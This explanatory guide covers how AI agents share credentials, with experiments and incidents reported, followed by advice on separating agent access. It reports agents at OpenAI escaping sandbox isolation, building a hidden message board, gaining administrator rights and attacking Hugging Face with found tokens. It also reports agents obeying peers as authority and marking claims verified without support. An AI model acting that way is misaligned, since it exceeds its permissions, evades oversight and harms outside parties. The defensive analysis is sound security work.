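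The first row can't show whether claiming an official role makes failure more likely, because the coordinator failed every time even without that claim. Such a claim may make failure more likely in other cases. Boots cites work by Meincke and colleagues, who found that appeals to authority can make models more likely to comply with objectionable requests.

The appeal to an earlier agreement had a clear effect. The coordinator had agreed only to prepare a brief and obtain a separate review, but the peer cited this agreement as a reason to release the brief. In 32 of the 60 matched pairs, the coordinator made the unapproved request only when it received this appeal, and the reverse never happened. Boots also ran 60 episodes with no earlier agreement, and the coordinator made an unapproved request in all of them. A written agreement with narrow limits may have restrained the coordinator until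 the peer reinterpreted it, but these extra episodes differed in other ways too, so this explanation is tentative.

Information about where a report came from made matters worse, and the experiment doesn't show why. Help with checking evidence and permission worked much better, but the coordinator still made an unapproved request in 15% of cases. A separate program compared every request with the user's actual approval and blocked all the unapproved ones. It was reliable because it didn't have to interpret the peer's message.

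The checks did not visibly reduce the coordinator's usefulness. In episodes without a misleading peer, it completed all 80 tasks both with and without the checks. Half of these tasks required an approved action, so an agent that refused everything would have failed them. The checks did lengthen the text the model had to read, which could raise running costs.

Another group of episodes shows why tests should measure usefulness as well as safety. The coordinator in these episodes had acknowledged an earlier message without agreeing to do anything. It made an unapproved request in only 4 of 60 episodes, but it never ordered the research and checking that its task required, and in 38 episodes it marked claims as verified without support. A credential refusal rate likewise doesn't show whether an agent did its task. GPT-6.1 Sol's 50 refusals in AE Studio's experiment are more impressive if it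 also repaired the pricing service, so a test should report both refusals and successful repairs.

None of Boots's episodes involved a credential, and Qwen3-4B is far less capable than the leading models of late 2026, so the percentages probably don't apply to those models. The distinction between a true statement and a permitted action still applies because it doesn't depend on the model.

### How the explanations fit together

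Some combinations of these explanations fit the evidence better than any single one. Failure to recognise a secret can explain why an agent forwards a file containing a key, but not why it discloses a token it was explicitly told to protect. In AE Studio's experiment, the offer of a repair gave agents a reason to disclose credentials, and many evidently didn't treat the owner's instruction as final. Peer influence may also have contributed, but the experiment didn't isolate its effect. The differences between models also suggest that training matters a great deal, since disclosure rates ranged from zero to 68% among agents with the same task and instructions.

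Suppose the coder in the example team asks the deployer for the deployment key, because an urgent repair is ready and the coordinator has approved its release. The deployer can work through the request as follows:

- **Sender.** The harness can confirm that the message really came from the coder. This rules out an impostor, but the coder may be repeating something that it read in a malicious file.
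- **Evidence.** The deployer can look up the coordinator's approval and the results of the coder's tests. Suppose that both are in order.
- **Permission.** The owner's list of credentials shows that the coder needs releases but has no need for the key. The coordinator approved a release, and it has no authority to give away the key either.

The deployer should therefore run the release itself instead of sending the key. Customers get their repair just as quickly, although the coder may have to wait for its next release if the deployer is busy.

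The same questions would have been enough to decide whether to accept the repair offered on AE Studio's board. The coding agents didn't know who the 24 other agents were. The repair was genuine, so testing it would have shown that it worked. But the owner had forbidden disclosure of the token, whether or not the repair worked.

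## What happened on Moltbook and in OpenAI's research systems

AE Studio created its message board for an experiment. In 2026, credentials also spread on the social network Moltbook and on a message board that agents set up inside OpenAI's research systems, though nobody had planned to study the problem in either place. Sharing was only one of several problems in each case. Tracing each credential from its issuer to the moment it stopped working helps separate the causes.

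### Moltbook's tokens and the keys in its messages

Moltbook issued a bearer token to each agent that registered, so anyone who had the token could post and send messages as that agent. Moltbook also kept every token in its database. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security firm Wiz, explains that anyone on the internet could read and change this database. Wiz reported the problem on January 31, 2026.

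Moltbook's database was exposed because the site had not set rules for which records a visitor could see. Its database service, Supabase, gives each customer a key that can safely appear in the code of public web pages only if those rules are in place. Without them, Moltbook's public key gave full access, even if no agent had shared or lost a credential. Moltbook's founder had said publicly that an AI wrote all of the site's code.

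Wiz puts the number of exposed tokens at 1.5 million. The figure is plausible, because every agent's record contained a token and Moltbook advertised 1.5 million registered agents. Fortune (2026) gives the same number but took it from Wiz. The agents belonged to only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 each, and a simple program could have registered millions more. Many of the tokens probably belonged to unused accounts.

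The database also contained 4,060 private conversations between agents. Some included credentials for other services, such as OpenAI API keys in plain text. A thief could therefore run up charges on the key owners' OpenAI accounts, in addition to impersonating agents on Moltbook with stolen tokens.

It is unclear who sent the keys. Wiz writes in one passage that agents shared them with one another, and in another that users shared them because they assumed the messages were private. Both may be true, since people could post through agents' accounts and Moltbook couldn't tell them from agents. The messages confirm that people or agents shared keys this way, but Wiz doesn't say why anyone sent them or how many it saw, so there is no leak rate to compare with AE Studio's.

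Moltbook's misconfigured database would have let outsiders read all 1.5 million tokens even if nobody had ever sent a key in a message. The OpenAI keys became public because they had been sent in messages that the database exposed. If the database had been set up properly, only the recipients of those messages would have seen the keys.

Moltbook secured the table of tokens 83 minutes after Wiz reported the database fault, and the private messages 44 minutes later. Wiz then found that outsiders could still edit any post, and it changed one to prove this. An attacker could have used the same access to rewrite a popular post so that it asked agents for their keys. Just under three hours after the first report, Moltbook closed the last gap that Wiz had found.

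Wiz's timeline lists database repairs but no token reset, so tokens copied before then may have kept working. The OpenAI keys would have worked until their owners revoked them at OpenAI. An owner would first have to know that the agent had sent the key, and most agents in AE Studio's experiment didn't volunteer this.

### Requests for keys in Moltbook's public posts

10a Labs' *When Agents Talk* (2026) examined what agents were likely to read on the platform. It used an AI model to classify 228,684 public posts collected from January 28 to February 13, 2026, and the model classified 18.28% of them as harmful. The posts came from about 39,500 accounts, less than 3% of the number registered, which fits the suspicion that most of the exposed tokens belonged to inactive accounts.

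| Category | Posts | Share of all posts |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 29,449 | 12.88% |
| Toxic | 8,453 | 3.70% |
| Malicious | 3,378 | 1.48% |
| Harmful, with no category assigned | 513 | 0.22% |

The manipulative category is the largest and the least reliable. It covers posts that use pressure such as exaggerated affection, appeals to fear and demands for obedience, even if they don't ask for anything valuable. Specialists who checked a sample of about 400 posts disagreed with the model most often about this category, and 10a Labs warns that it may include harmless material.

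One person may also have greatly affected the total. Two spam campaigns, probably by the same operator, produced 7,179 posts on January 31, including about 5,000 in one minute. If the model classified all of these as harmful, the rate for the remaining posts was 15.6%.

The malicious posts matter more for credentials. A cybersecurity expert reviewed those that the model flagged. One post complained about an owner who shared API keys all the time, then asked other agents, "What are some of your secret API keys?" Another offered free use of an AI model through an outside service, whose operator could have read everything the agent sent. A third told agents to install a program that secretly collected their keys. The study doesn't count such attempts separately, and the malicious category also includes trading scams and misinformation, so 1.48% is not the rate of attempted credential theft.

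Harmful posts often appeared in ordinary discussions about agents' tools and automated work, so an owner couldn't protect an agent simply by keeping it to the useful parts of the site. 10a Labs measured only what agents might encounter, not whether any of them complied. Keys were requested in public posts and appeared in private messages, but there is no evidence that the posts led to the messages.

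### One shared credential in OpenAI's research systems

The second incident began with a credential that OpenAI issued on purpose. OpenAI trains and tests its agents in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers. Agents sometimes needed to install software there, so the company ran an internal server, built on a product called Artifactory, that supplied approved packages. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), many workloads received the same credential for this server. (A workload is a single computing job, such as one agent's attempt at a task.)

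The credential let agents upload files to the server as well as download packages from it. On May 12, 2026, an agent that lacked a file for its task left a note asking any other agent to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own, and the server gradually became a message board. OpenAI had meant most of these agents to work separately. The agents didn't need a security flaw to do this, because the credential already permitted it.

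On June 26, agents combined the shared credential with a flaw in the server to obtain administrator rights. They also used the board to share credentials and other discoveries. Their activity grew so heavy that the server failed on July 4. Over the next two days, OpenAI revoked the agents' credentials, rebuilt the server and stopped giving the shared credential to new workloads. By then, agents had been using that credential to exchange messages for nearly eight weeks.

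OpenAI had earlier opportunities to act. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using the board. On June 27, an alert led security staff to the board, but the people on call advised that the test did not have to stop. When OpenAI replaced the credential in July, the people leading the response did not yet understand how significant the agents' communication was. They repaired the server and restarted the tests on July 7.

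The next day, agents set up a new board that required no login. Removing the shared credential had closed the route agents had used to gain administrator rights, but it couldn't stop them from exchanging messages on a server that also accepted requests without a credential.

### The 14 Hugging Face tokens

Agents got past the isolation that OpenAI had set up to keep them off the internet. On July 10, one of them found 14 Hugging Face access tokens already exposed in a public dataset. The agent confirmed that they allowed changes to users' accounts, then posted the tokens on the board for the other agents.

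OpenAI asked the evaluation group METR and the nonprofit Redwood Research to investigate what the agents did. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the same discovery but mentions two working credentials instead of 14. OpenAI's number is probably more accurate, because its technical report identifies where the tokens came from and gives the time of the posting to the minute. The difference matters little, since a single working token was enough to give other agents access.

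METR counted about 1,200 agents on the new board between July 8 and July 13. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the tens of thousands of agents running in the tests never took part. The numbers are approximate because three investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read the records. Those AI agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident.

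Most agents that came to the board were stuck. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent must break into software through a particular flaw, which may be impossible for some tasks. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This fits the earlier explanation that pressure to finish makes an agent seek help from other agents, although agents with hard tasks also had more time to find the board.

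The search for tokens also began with a request on the board. According to METR, an agent wanted a restricted dataset on Hugging Face and asked whether anybody had credentials for the site. Other agents joined the search, and one found the tokens the next day. Much as on AE Studio's board, an agent found a key because a stranger had asked for one, though here nobody offered a repair in return.

Agents soon had more powerful credentials to share. On July 11, they exploited a flaw in Hugging Face's systems to obtain credentials for its production servers, the machines that run its public service. They posted these on the board within 26 minutes. One agent later used a production credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset. Another used a shared Hugging Face credential to obtain a pair of cloud storage keys, then posted on the board that the keys worked. By the end of July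 12, agents had also collected database passwords, tokens for the company's internal messaging and dozens of API keys for outside services.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. Some knew they were exceeding their task. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that paused because its instructions didn't cover real outside systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Like the coordinator in Boots's experiment, the first agent wrongly treated a peer's message as authorisation, which the peer wasn't entitled to give. A few other agents read the board and declined to take part.

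### When the credentials stopped working

Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13, and METR found that some of them noticed. One tried a token, found it was no longer valid, and posted a warning so that the others wouldn't waste time on it. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had revoked and replaced the affected credentials and had begun replacing others as a precaution. It also advised all users to replace their tokens. Neither company says when each of the 14 user tokens stopped working.

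At that point Hugging Face didn't know whose agents had attacked it, and OpenAI didn't know that its own were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, a summary by software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI began revoking credentials on its own side on July 19. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' stored files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, which suggested that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

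Hugging Face could revoke its credentials without knowing who had them, because the issuer of a token decides whether it works. OpenAI had a harder problem with its package server, because on July 13 agents stole the key it used to sign administrator tokens. Anyone with that key can make new tokens that the server will accept, so revoking the existing ones isn't enough.

Earlier agents also left stolen key material on the server. On July 19, agents running a different model found it and used it to regain administrator access, without needing to communicate with the agents that had stolen it. That same day, agents read 956 secrets in OpenAI's cloud storage for credentials. Because other agents can reuse leftover keys, team owners have reason to search old files for them even after the agents that wrote those files are gone.

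Besides issuing new credentials, OpenAI's staff deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and shut 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages. They blocked the research sandboxes from the package server, then removed the server from that environment. OpenAI has since narrowed its workloads' access to other networks, expanded its monitoring of how accounts and credentials are used, and added tripwires that raise an alarm when an intruder touches them. It is also training its models to stay within their permissions when they find exposed credentials, and to stop when a task turns out to be impossible.

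OpenAI reports that these measures caused significant costs and delays to its research, and agents that used to install software from the package server now have to get it some other way. A company with four agents would hardly need most of these measures. It could, at much lower cost, copy OpenAI's first step and stop issuing the same credential to every workload.

### What the reduced safeguards limit

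OpenAI's agents ran with weaker safeguards than its customers' agents do. To measure its models' full capabilities, the company turned off the filters that block dangerous hacking requests. The tests also lacked the standing instructions that customers' agents receive, the second model that reviews risky actions, and the monitoring of agents' written reasoning. METR attributes about 95% of the agents to an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were versions of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial product.

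After the incident, OpenAI repeated the test with the instructions and surrounding software of its ChatGPT product and found that attempts to compromise infrastructure outside the task could become more than 100 times rarer. The result is preliminary and comes from OpenAI itself, but the difference is so large that the incident is a poor guide to how often ordinary agents would break into another company. The tasks were also unusual, because few business agents are told to attack software, given a job that may be impossible, and allowed enough computing budget to keep trying for days.

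The comparison is less informative about key sharing because OpenAI measured attacks on infrastructure, and an agent can post a token to a teammate without attacking anything. GPT-5.6 Sol also posted its token at least once in AE Studio's experiment, presumably with the commercial version's safeguards in place. Those safeguards probably also reduce sharing, but nobody has published a figure for this from the incident.

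Safeguards on a model also don't change what a credential permits. The shared credential gave every workload the same rights whichever model was running, and anyone who found the public tokens could have used them. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have since said their models also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

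### Comparing the causes

Across the two incidents, sharing between agents was rarely the first thing to go wrong. The table lists what made each harm possible and how much sharing contributed.

| Harm | What made it possible | What sharing added |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders could read Moltbook's tokens | Missing database rules | Nothing |
| Outsiders could read OpenAI keys on Moltbook | Missing database rules | It put the keys in the messages |
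| Agents built the first board at OpenAI | One credential issued to many workloads | Nothing, since OpenAI handed it out |
| Agents used Hugging Face users' accounts | Tokens already public | More agents could use them |
| Agents entered Hugging Face's servers | Flaws in both companies' systems | Agents could use credentials they hadn't stolen |
| Agents regained administrator rights on July 19 | A stolen signing key that still worked | A later group could continue the work |

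The entry about Hugging Face's servers is the hardest to judge. METR found that the agent that discovered the 14 tokens was also the first to get data out of a Hugging Face server. It already had the tokens, so it might well have done this without posting them. But it had looked for credentials because of a request on the board, and a different agent then ran commands on the servers. METR concludes that the group reached some milestones in the wider effort that even a very long-lived agent probably couldn't have reached alone.

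Publicly exposed tokens were a danger even without the board. In May, agents had already found and used about seven exposed Hugging Face tokens in unrelated tasks. OpenAI doesn't regard communication between agents as harmful in itself, and even if it had prevented every message in July, agents could still have ended up with somebody else's credentials. The board mainly made access spread faster and to more agents. Within a day or two, it gave hundreds of agents the access that one had found.

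The largest exposure on Moltbook and the first board at OpenAI both came from access that the operator had set too wide. A rule that only forbade agents to send keys would therefore have prevented little on Moltbook and would not have affected OpenAI's first board. Operators can narrow access without predicting what any agent will do, so this is a good place to start.

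## Replacing a shared key with separate access for each agent

Suppose the owner of the example team set it up the easy way, with one settings file that gave all four agents the search key, the repository token and the cloud deployment key. To separate their access, the owner first lists the credentials. The owner then gives each agent a responsible human and its own identity, meaning an account or identifier that no other agent uses, so that a service can record its requests separately. Finally, the owner works out which actions each agent's job needs, issues credentials that expire soon and permit little beyond those actions, and logs each agent's use of them.

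### How common shared credentials are

Postman, which makes software for building and testing APIs, surveyed nearly 9,000 developers, architects and executives in 2026. Three in ten let agents log in with the same credentials as any other program that calls their APIs (Pogorelec, 2026, *AI agent API security hasn't caught up with agents already running*). About a third give each agent its own identity. About four in ten haven't worked out how to handle credentials and identity for agents.

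The survey question was about agents sharing credentials with ordinary programs, which differs slightly from agents sharing with one another. Still, a company that gives an agent the same key as its scripts probably hasn't made a separate key for each agent. Only a quarter of the organisations run agents in production, so if both percentages cover all respondents, some of the three in ten must be describing trials or plans.

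In Postman's survey, better-organised companies were more likely to let agents share credentials. Postman classifies companies as API-first if they design an API before the software around it. These companies are more likely to keep a list of their agents and to give each one an identity, yet 43.2% of them let agents use ordinary credentials, compared with 23.0% of companies that aren't API-first at all. They also run many more agents, so there are more occasions for an agent to borrow a key, and the rate per agent could be lower. Postman warns that the survey shows only a correlation, and that executives, who may not know what their teams do every day, are overrepresented in the API-first group.

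Lack of awareness is probably not the main cause. In Postman's *2025 State of the API Report*, 46% of developers worried that AI systems would share or leak API credentials.

### A disputed deletion

A shared key causes trouble when somebody has to explain an action. Suppose the cloud provider's log records that a request made with the deployment key deleted a server customers were using.

All four agents have the deployment key, so the owner has to search four session logs to find out which agent sent the request. The request may not appear in any of them, because a script that the coding agent started could have sent it without printing anything. An outsider with a copied key would have left the same entry in the cloud provider's log.

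If only the deployer had the key, the owner would know to investigate it first. The deployer still might not be at fault, since another agent might have obtained its key or asked it to delete the server. The harness should therefore record which agent used a credential, the task it was used for, and the message that led to the request.

The owner also has to stop further damage before the investigation ends. Revoking the shared key stops every agent that depends on it, and the owner must then distribute a replacement, possibly to the same agent that deleted the server. To avoid this disruption, an owner may leave the key active while looking for proof. With separate credentials, the owner can suspend the deployer immediately and let the researcher and the coder keep working.

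### Working through the example team

The inventory starts from the map of where credentials travel, but it also has to cover what each agent can do. In Help Net Security's *A five-part inventory for your AI agent credentials* (2026), Roy Katmor, who runs a company that sells identity software, recommends recording five things for each agent: its owner and purpose, the tools it can reach, the credentials it uses, its effective authority, and its behaviour when it runs. Effective authority is everything the agent's accounts permit, including permissions left over from earlier jobs. For instance, the coder's job may be to repair one project while its account still has access to three.

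Owners should search machines for stored secrets as well as ask people about them. Chehab (2026), in *Enterprises*, describes how Postman scanned its engineers' computers and found that a single laptop accounted for 14% of total risk. The scan did not write the secrets to its own log, which would have created another copy.

Next, the owner gives each agent its own account and names a person who approves changes to its access, receives alerts about it and eventually shuts it down. One person can do this for all four agents, but the credentials should belong to the agents' accounts, not to that person's. Winterford, Vakil and colleagues (2025) point out in *Threat Research*, a study by the login-software company Okta, that deleting a user's account often deletes the API tokens created under it. If the owner left the company, the deployer could stop working the same day. The opposite problem,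 agents that keep their access after their job ends, is probably more common, since only 9% of respondents in Postman's 2026 survey have a process for retiring an agent.

Listing the actions an agent needs is easiest when its developers have fixed its tools in advance. Before the first run of a sales and marketing agent called Yoda, Postman read the code of the agent's tools and used it to list 16 credentials, 12 service providers and 42 endpoints (the addresses at which an API accepts particular requests). The company blocked everything not on the list.

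This method would work for the researcher, which has one search tool. It would miss some of what the coder does, because the coder writes and runs programs that can call services not mentioned in any of its tools. The owner could log the coder's requests during two weeks of ordinary work and then decide which to allow. Each request needs a decision because some may have been mistakes.

The result for the team might look like this:

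| Agent | Actions it needs | Credential | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | Send search queries, up to a daily spending limit | Search key | 90 days, the shortest the service offers |
| Coder | Read and write code in one project | Repository token | 1 hour, renewed while a task is open |
| Deployer | Release software and restart servers, but not delete them | Deployment token | 15 minutes |
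| Coordinator | Assign tasks and read results | None outside the team | None |

The coordinator needs no outside credential, but it should have an identity within the team so the harness can record which tasks it assigned.

Finally, the owner has to keep the credentials apart on the machines themselves. If all four agents run under the same user account on one computer, the researcher can open the deployer's settings file. Separate user accounts may not prevent this. Winterford and colleagues found that every user of the computer could read the default settings files of Claude Desktop, Cursor and VS Code, three programs that developers use with AI models. The owner should restrict those files, start each agent with only its own environment variables, and then have the researcher try to release software to confirm that the attempt fails.

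### What the counts measure and omit

With the shared settings file, all four agents hold all three credentials. After the change, each credential has only one holder, which cuts the number of holdings from 12 to three, a 75% reduction.

Shorter lifetimes reduce the exposure window, the longest time a stolen credential can keep working if nobody revokes it. A 90-day key lasts 8,640 times as long as a 15-minute token.

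The number of holdings doesn't reflect how much damage each credential could do. Suppose the owner scores the potential damage at 1 point for the search key, 10 for the repository token and 100 for the deployment key. The original 12 holdings then total 444 points. Taking the deployment key from the three agents that don't need it removes 300 points, while taking the search key from three agents removes only 3, even though both changes reduce the number of holdings to 9.

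These scores are invented, but an owner with time for only one change should still start with the researcher's copy of the deployment key, because the researcher reads strangers' web pages. Narrowing a key's scope would also lower the scores. A deployment key that can't delete servers is less dangerous than one that can, even if just as many agents hold it.

The figure of 8,640 greatly overstates the reduction in risk. A program can delete every server in seconds, so a thief who is ready to act needs far less than 15 minutes. Short lifetimes help most against copies found later, such as those of the repository token in logs and shared memory.

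The figure also holds only if a thief can't renew the token. Something has to obtain a new token every 15 minutes, often with a longer-lived refresh token. If an agent leaks the refresh token too, the thief can keep requesting new tokens until somebody revokes it. The harness should therefore keep the refresh token where the model and its scripts can't read it.

Chehab objects that short-lived tokens "merely shrink the window of attack", because the agent still holds a secret, and he would rather keep keys away from agents entirely. Postman sells a product that does this, so it has an interest in the argument, but a thief who acts quickly can indeed use a token before it expires. Short-lived tokens are still worthwhile for the many teams that can't yet keep every key away from their agents.

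### Current OWASP and NIST guidance

OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 lists "Identity and Privilege Abuse" third, as ASI03. According to *OWASP ASI03 Explained*, a summary by the security company Zealynx, the item covers agents without distinct identities, including those that share an identity across users or customers. *OWASP Just Ranked Agent Identity Abuse as the #3 Risk*, a blog post by the developer The Nexus Guard, says one of OWASP's examples is a privileged agent that shares its full credentials with a less privileged one. According to Palo Alto Networks, an agent can also gain unintended access through cached credentials and inherited roles, so owners should look for both when they work out an agent's effective authority.

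PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, from another security vendor, recommends credentials limited to one task and a short time, which matches the procedure above. It also recommends a permission check for every action. This adds protection because a correctly scoped token still lets the deployer restart servers when no task requires it. A check could compare each restart with the list of open tasks, much as a separate program compared requests with the user's approval in Boots's experiment. But somebody has to keep the task list accurate, or the check will block urgent repairs.

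NIST hasn't yet issued recommendations this specific. Its draft paper of February 5, 2026, by Booth and colleagues, consists mostly of questions, such as how organisations should identify agents and control what they do. Attribit ID's *What NIST's AI Agent Governance Work Means for Your Board* lists the draft's five subjects as identification, authorisation, delegation of access, logging, and tracking of data flows, and notes that the draft isn't binding. An owner can use the list to check for gaps. The example team's procedure covers identification, authorisation and logging, but it doesn't yet cover delegation of access between agents, and it relies on the earlier map for data flows.

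NIST may publish a practical guide later. It proposes to build a demonstration with commercially available products and publish what it learns, according to *Shaping the future of AI security*, a summary by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The draft drew over 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In November 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, had a summary of these comments and was still inviting more. (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the draft used "AI".) Companies that wait for final guidance before separating their agents' access could therefore wait some time.

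### Administration, long tasks and coarse scopes

Separate identities add administrative work, but not much in the example team, where only one agent needs each credential. The owner can remove nine holdings without issuing any new credentials. The work grows when several agents need the same service. If the researcher also had to read the code, the owner would need to issue a second repository token with read-only scope. The number of credentials rises faster when each agent uses many services. Ten agents like Yoda could need 160 credentials.

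Replacing keys by hand is a large part of the burden. *Key And Token Rotation Needs An API In An Agentic Age* (Lane, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a person logs into a dashboard, clicks "regenerate", and copies and pastes the new value. At ten minutes per key, 160 replacements would take almost 27 hours. A token that expires after 15 minutes needs replacing 96 times a day, which is practical only if the service lets software request new ones. That software becomes a valuable target, so the owner should run it where no agent can reach it.

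Short-lived tokens can also interrupt long tasks. Suppose a release takes 40 minutes and the deployer's token expires after 15, leaving some servers with the new software and others with the old. The deployer might then look for another key, as blocked agents tend to do.

The harness can prevent this by renewing the token until the release ends. Renewal doesn't restrain a deployer that misbehaves during the release, but it limits how long a copied token works elsewhere. If the cloud provider doesn't support renewal, the owner can issue a one-hour token for each release. That quadruples the exposure window, but a 90-day key would last 2,160 times as long as the one-hour token. For most teams, an interrupted release is probably worse than the extra 45 minutes of exposure.

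Coarse scopes are harder to work around, because the service decides which scopes it offers. Chehab says most APIs lack fine-grained scopes. Winterford and colleagues examined plugins that connect security products to Microsoft Security Copilot, an AI assistant for security staff. They found that 75% supported API keys, 20% supported a username and password, and only 5% supported OAuth 2.0.

OAuth 2.0 doesn't guarantee narrow access either. The remote MCP servers that the study assessed gave an agent the same access as the user who authorised it. On a server from the software company Atlassian, an administrator couldn't let agents edit wiki pages without also letting them change support tickets. These findings date from June 2025, and some of the products may have improved since.

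When a service's scopes are too broad, the owner can often restrict access in other ways. The deployer could have its own cloud account containing only the servers it maintains, so that even a token with full rights can't affect anything else. A spending limit on the search key caps the charges it can incur. Some services also accept a token only from certain network addresses, which makes a stolen copy useless to most thieves. The owner can also use a gateway, a program between the agents and the service that forwards only approved kinds of request. A gateway can enforce almost any limit, but somebody has to maintain it, and the agents lose access to the service whenever it fails.

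Tight scopes block some legitimate work, so agents should report refused requests to the owner, who should review the reports often, especially in the first weeks. If the same refusal keeps blocking legitimate work, the scope is too narrow, and the owner should widen it before an agent finds a way around the restriction.

### When a shared key is still reasonable

Suppose the team grows to five researchers, all with the same job, and the search company issues only one key per account. Opening five accounts would mean five bills and five keys to replace, and each researcher would still have the same access. The harness can instead hold one key and attach it to each search, recording which researcher made the request. The owner can then trace an unexpected bill to one agent and have the harness refuse that agent's searches while the others continue. This works only if the researchers can't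 read the key.

A shared key may also be acceptable in a short trial with made-up data, if it gives access to nothing else and the owner revokes it when the trial ends. Sharing a key is also reasonable for read-only access to public information, since the worst likely outcome is a large bill. OpenAI's shared credential for its package server might have been acceptable if it had allowed only downloads.

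Before sharing any key, the owner should consider whether the team could cope with losing it without warning. Five researchers who share a search engine key can manage without it for an hour while the owner replaces it. If four agents shared the deployment key, the owner might have to revoke it in the middle of a release without knowing which agent had misused it.

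## Letting one agent act for another without giving it the key

Separate accounts limit what each agent in the example team can do, but the deployer's token still permits any release at any time. When the coordinator asks the deployer to release version 2.4 of the web application, the cloud provider checks only the deployer's token, so it can't tell whether the owner approved that release, whether the coordinator asked for it, or whether the deployer misread the message.

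The owner can instead use token exchange or a macaroon to give the deployer a right that covers only this release. Binding a token to a private key makes leaked copies useless without that key, and a credential broker keeps the secret away from the agents. The owner can combine these mechanisms because they protect against different things.

### Exchanging an approval for a narrower token

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, define a standard way for a program to trade one token for another (RFC 8693). The trade takes place at an authorization server, the service that issues tokens. A release of version 2.4 could go as follows:

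1. The owner approves the release. The authorization server issues the coordinator's harness a token that represents this approval and that only the authorization server accepts.
2. The coordinator asks the deployer to release version 2.4. Its harness attaches the token to the request, outside the text that the deployer's model reads.
3. The deployer's harness sends the authorization server two tokens. The subject token is the owner's approval, which identifies the person the deployer is acting for. The actor token identifies the deployer itself. The harness also names the service it wants to use and the scope it needs.
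4. The authorization server checks both tokens against its own rules. It then issues a new token that permits the release of version 2.4 and expires after one minute.
5. The deployer's harness presents the new token to the cloud provider, which carries out the release.

The new token records who is acting for whom. It lists the owner as the subject and the deployer as the current actor, with the coordinator nested inside the deployer's entry as an earlier actor. If the release goes wrong, the cloud provider's log can show all three.

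The owner's approval can also name the deployer as the party allowed to act on it. A server that checks this field will refuse to exchange a copy sent by the researcher. But the server has to verify who is asking, because Jones and colleagues warn that without this check, anyone with a stolen token could trade it for others.

The actor token is optional in the standard. Without it, the new token identifies only the owner, and the cloud provider can't tell the deployer from the owner. Jones and colleagues call this impersonation. Impersonation makes a disputed deletion almost as hard to investigate as it was with a shared key, so the owner should set the authorization server to require an actor token.

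The standard allows the new token to be narrower but doesn't require it. In both of the detailed examples in its appendix, the new token has the same scope as the one submitted. Requesting several permissions at once can also grant more access than needed. If the deployer requests "release" and "restart" for both the test server and the production server, the token covers all four combinations, although the deployer may have needed only a restart on one server and a release on the other. Two separate requests would avoid this.

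Revoking the owner's approval doesn't by default stop a token that the deployer has already obtained with it, because the exchange creates no lasting link between the tokens. This hardly matters if the new token lasts one minute, but the owner may need to revoke both if it lasts an hour.

Under the standard, the cloud provider must also ignore the record of earlier actors when it decides whether to allow a request, so the provider can't refuse a release because the request began with the researcher. The draft *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard has no common rules for preserving and checking the record over several exchanges, and proposes six ways to do so. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a consistent way to record actors in different kinds of token. Until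 companies agree on such rules, an owner should test whether the record survives each handover, especially if another company runs one of the agents.

### Restrictions that a holder can add but not remove

Token exchange needs a call to the authorization server at every handover. *Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) describes a bearer token that its holder can restrict without contacting anyone. The first version comes from the service that will accept the token. Each holder can then add restrictions, which the paper calls caveats, before passing the token on.

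The signatures rely on a calculation called HMAC, which combines a secret key with a message to produce a short string. Anyone with the key and the message can repeat the calculation, but nobody can feasibly work backwards from the result to the key. The cloud provider starts with a secret root key *K* and a public identifier *id*, and computes the first signature:

s₀ = HMAC(K, id)

Whoever adds restriction number *i*, written cᵢ, uses the previous signature as the key for the next one:

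sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)

In the example team, the cloud provider could issue a macaroon that covers the web application, and the coordinator's harness could narrow the macaroon to one release.

| Who adds it | Text | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud provider | The identifier | s₀ = HMAC(K, id) |
| Cloud provider | project = web application | s₁ = HMAC(s₀, text) |
| Coordinator's harness | version = 2.4 | s₂ = HMAC(s₁, text) |
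| Coordinator's harness | time before 15:10 | s₃ = HMAC(s₂, text) |

The harness sends the deployer the identifier, the three restrictions and s₃, but none of the earlier signatures. When the deployer requests the release, the cloud provider repeats the calculations, starting from *K*, and compares its result with s₃. It also checks that the request meets every restriction.

If the deployer deletes the time limit, the cloud provider's calculation ends at s₂. The deployer has only s₃, which was computed with s₂ as the key, so it would have to reverse HMAC to find s₂. Changing "2.4" to "2.3" fails too, because the deployer would need s₁ to sign the new text. The deployer can add a later deadline, but the original one still applies because all the restrictions must hold at once.

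This protection disappears if an earlier signature leaks. Anyone who obtains the coordinator's original macaroon, which ends in s₁, can release any version. The coordinator had no outside credential before, but its harness now stores a fairly powerful one. The owner has to keep that credential away from the coordinator's model and scripts.

A restriction can also require proof from another service. The owner might run an approval service that confirms that version 2.4 is still approved:

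1. The coordinator's harness creates a fresh key and adds a restriction containing two encrypted copies of it. Only the approval service can read one copy, and only the cloud provider can read the other.
2. The deployer's harness sends the first copy to the approval service, together with the condition to check.
3. If the version is still approved, the approval service uses the key to sign a short-lived macaroon of its own.
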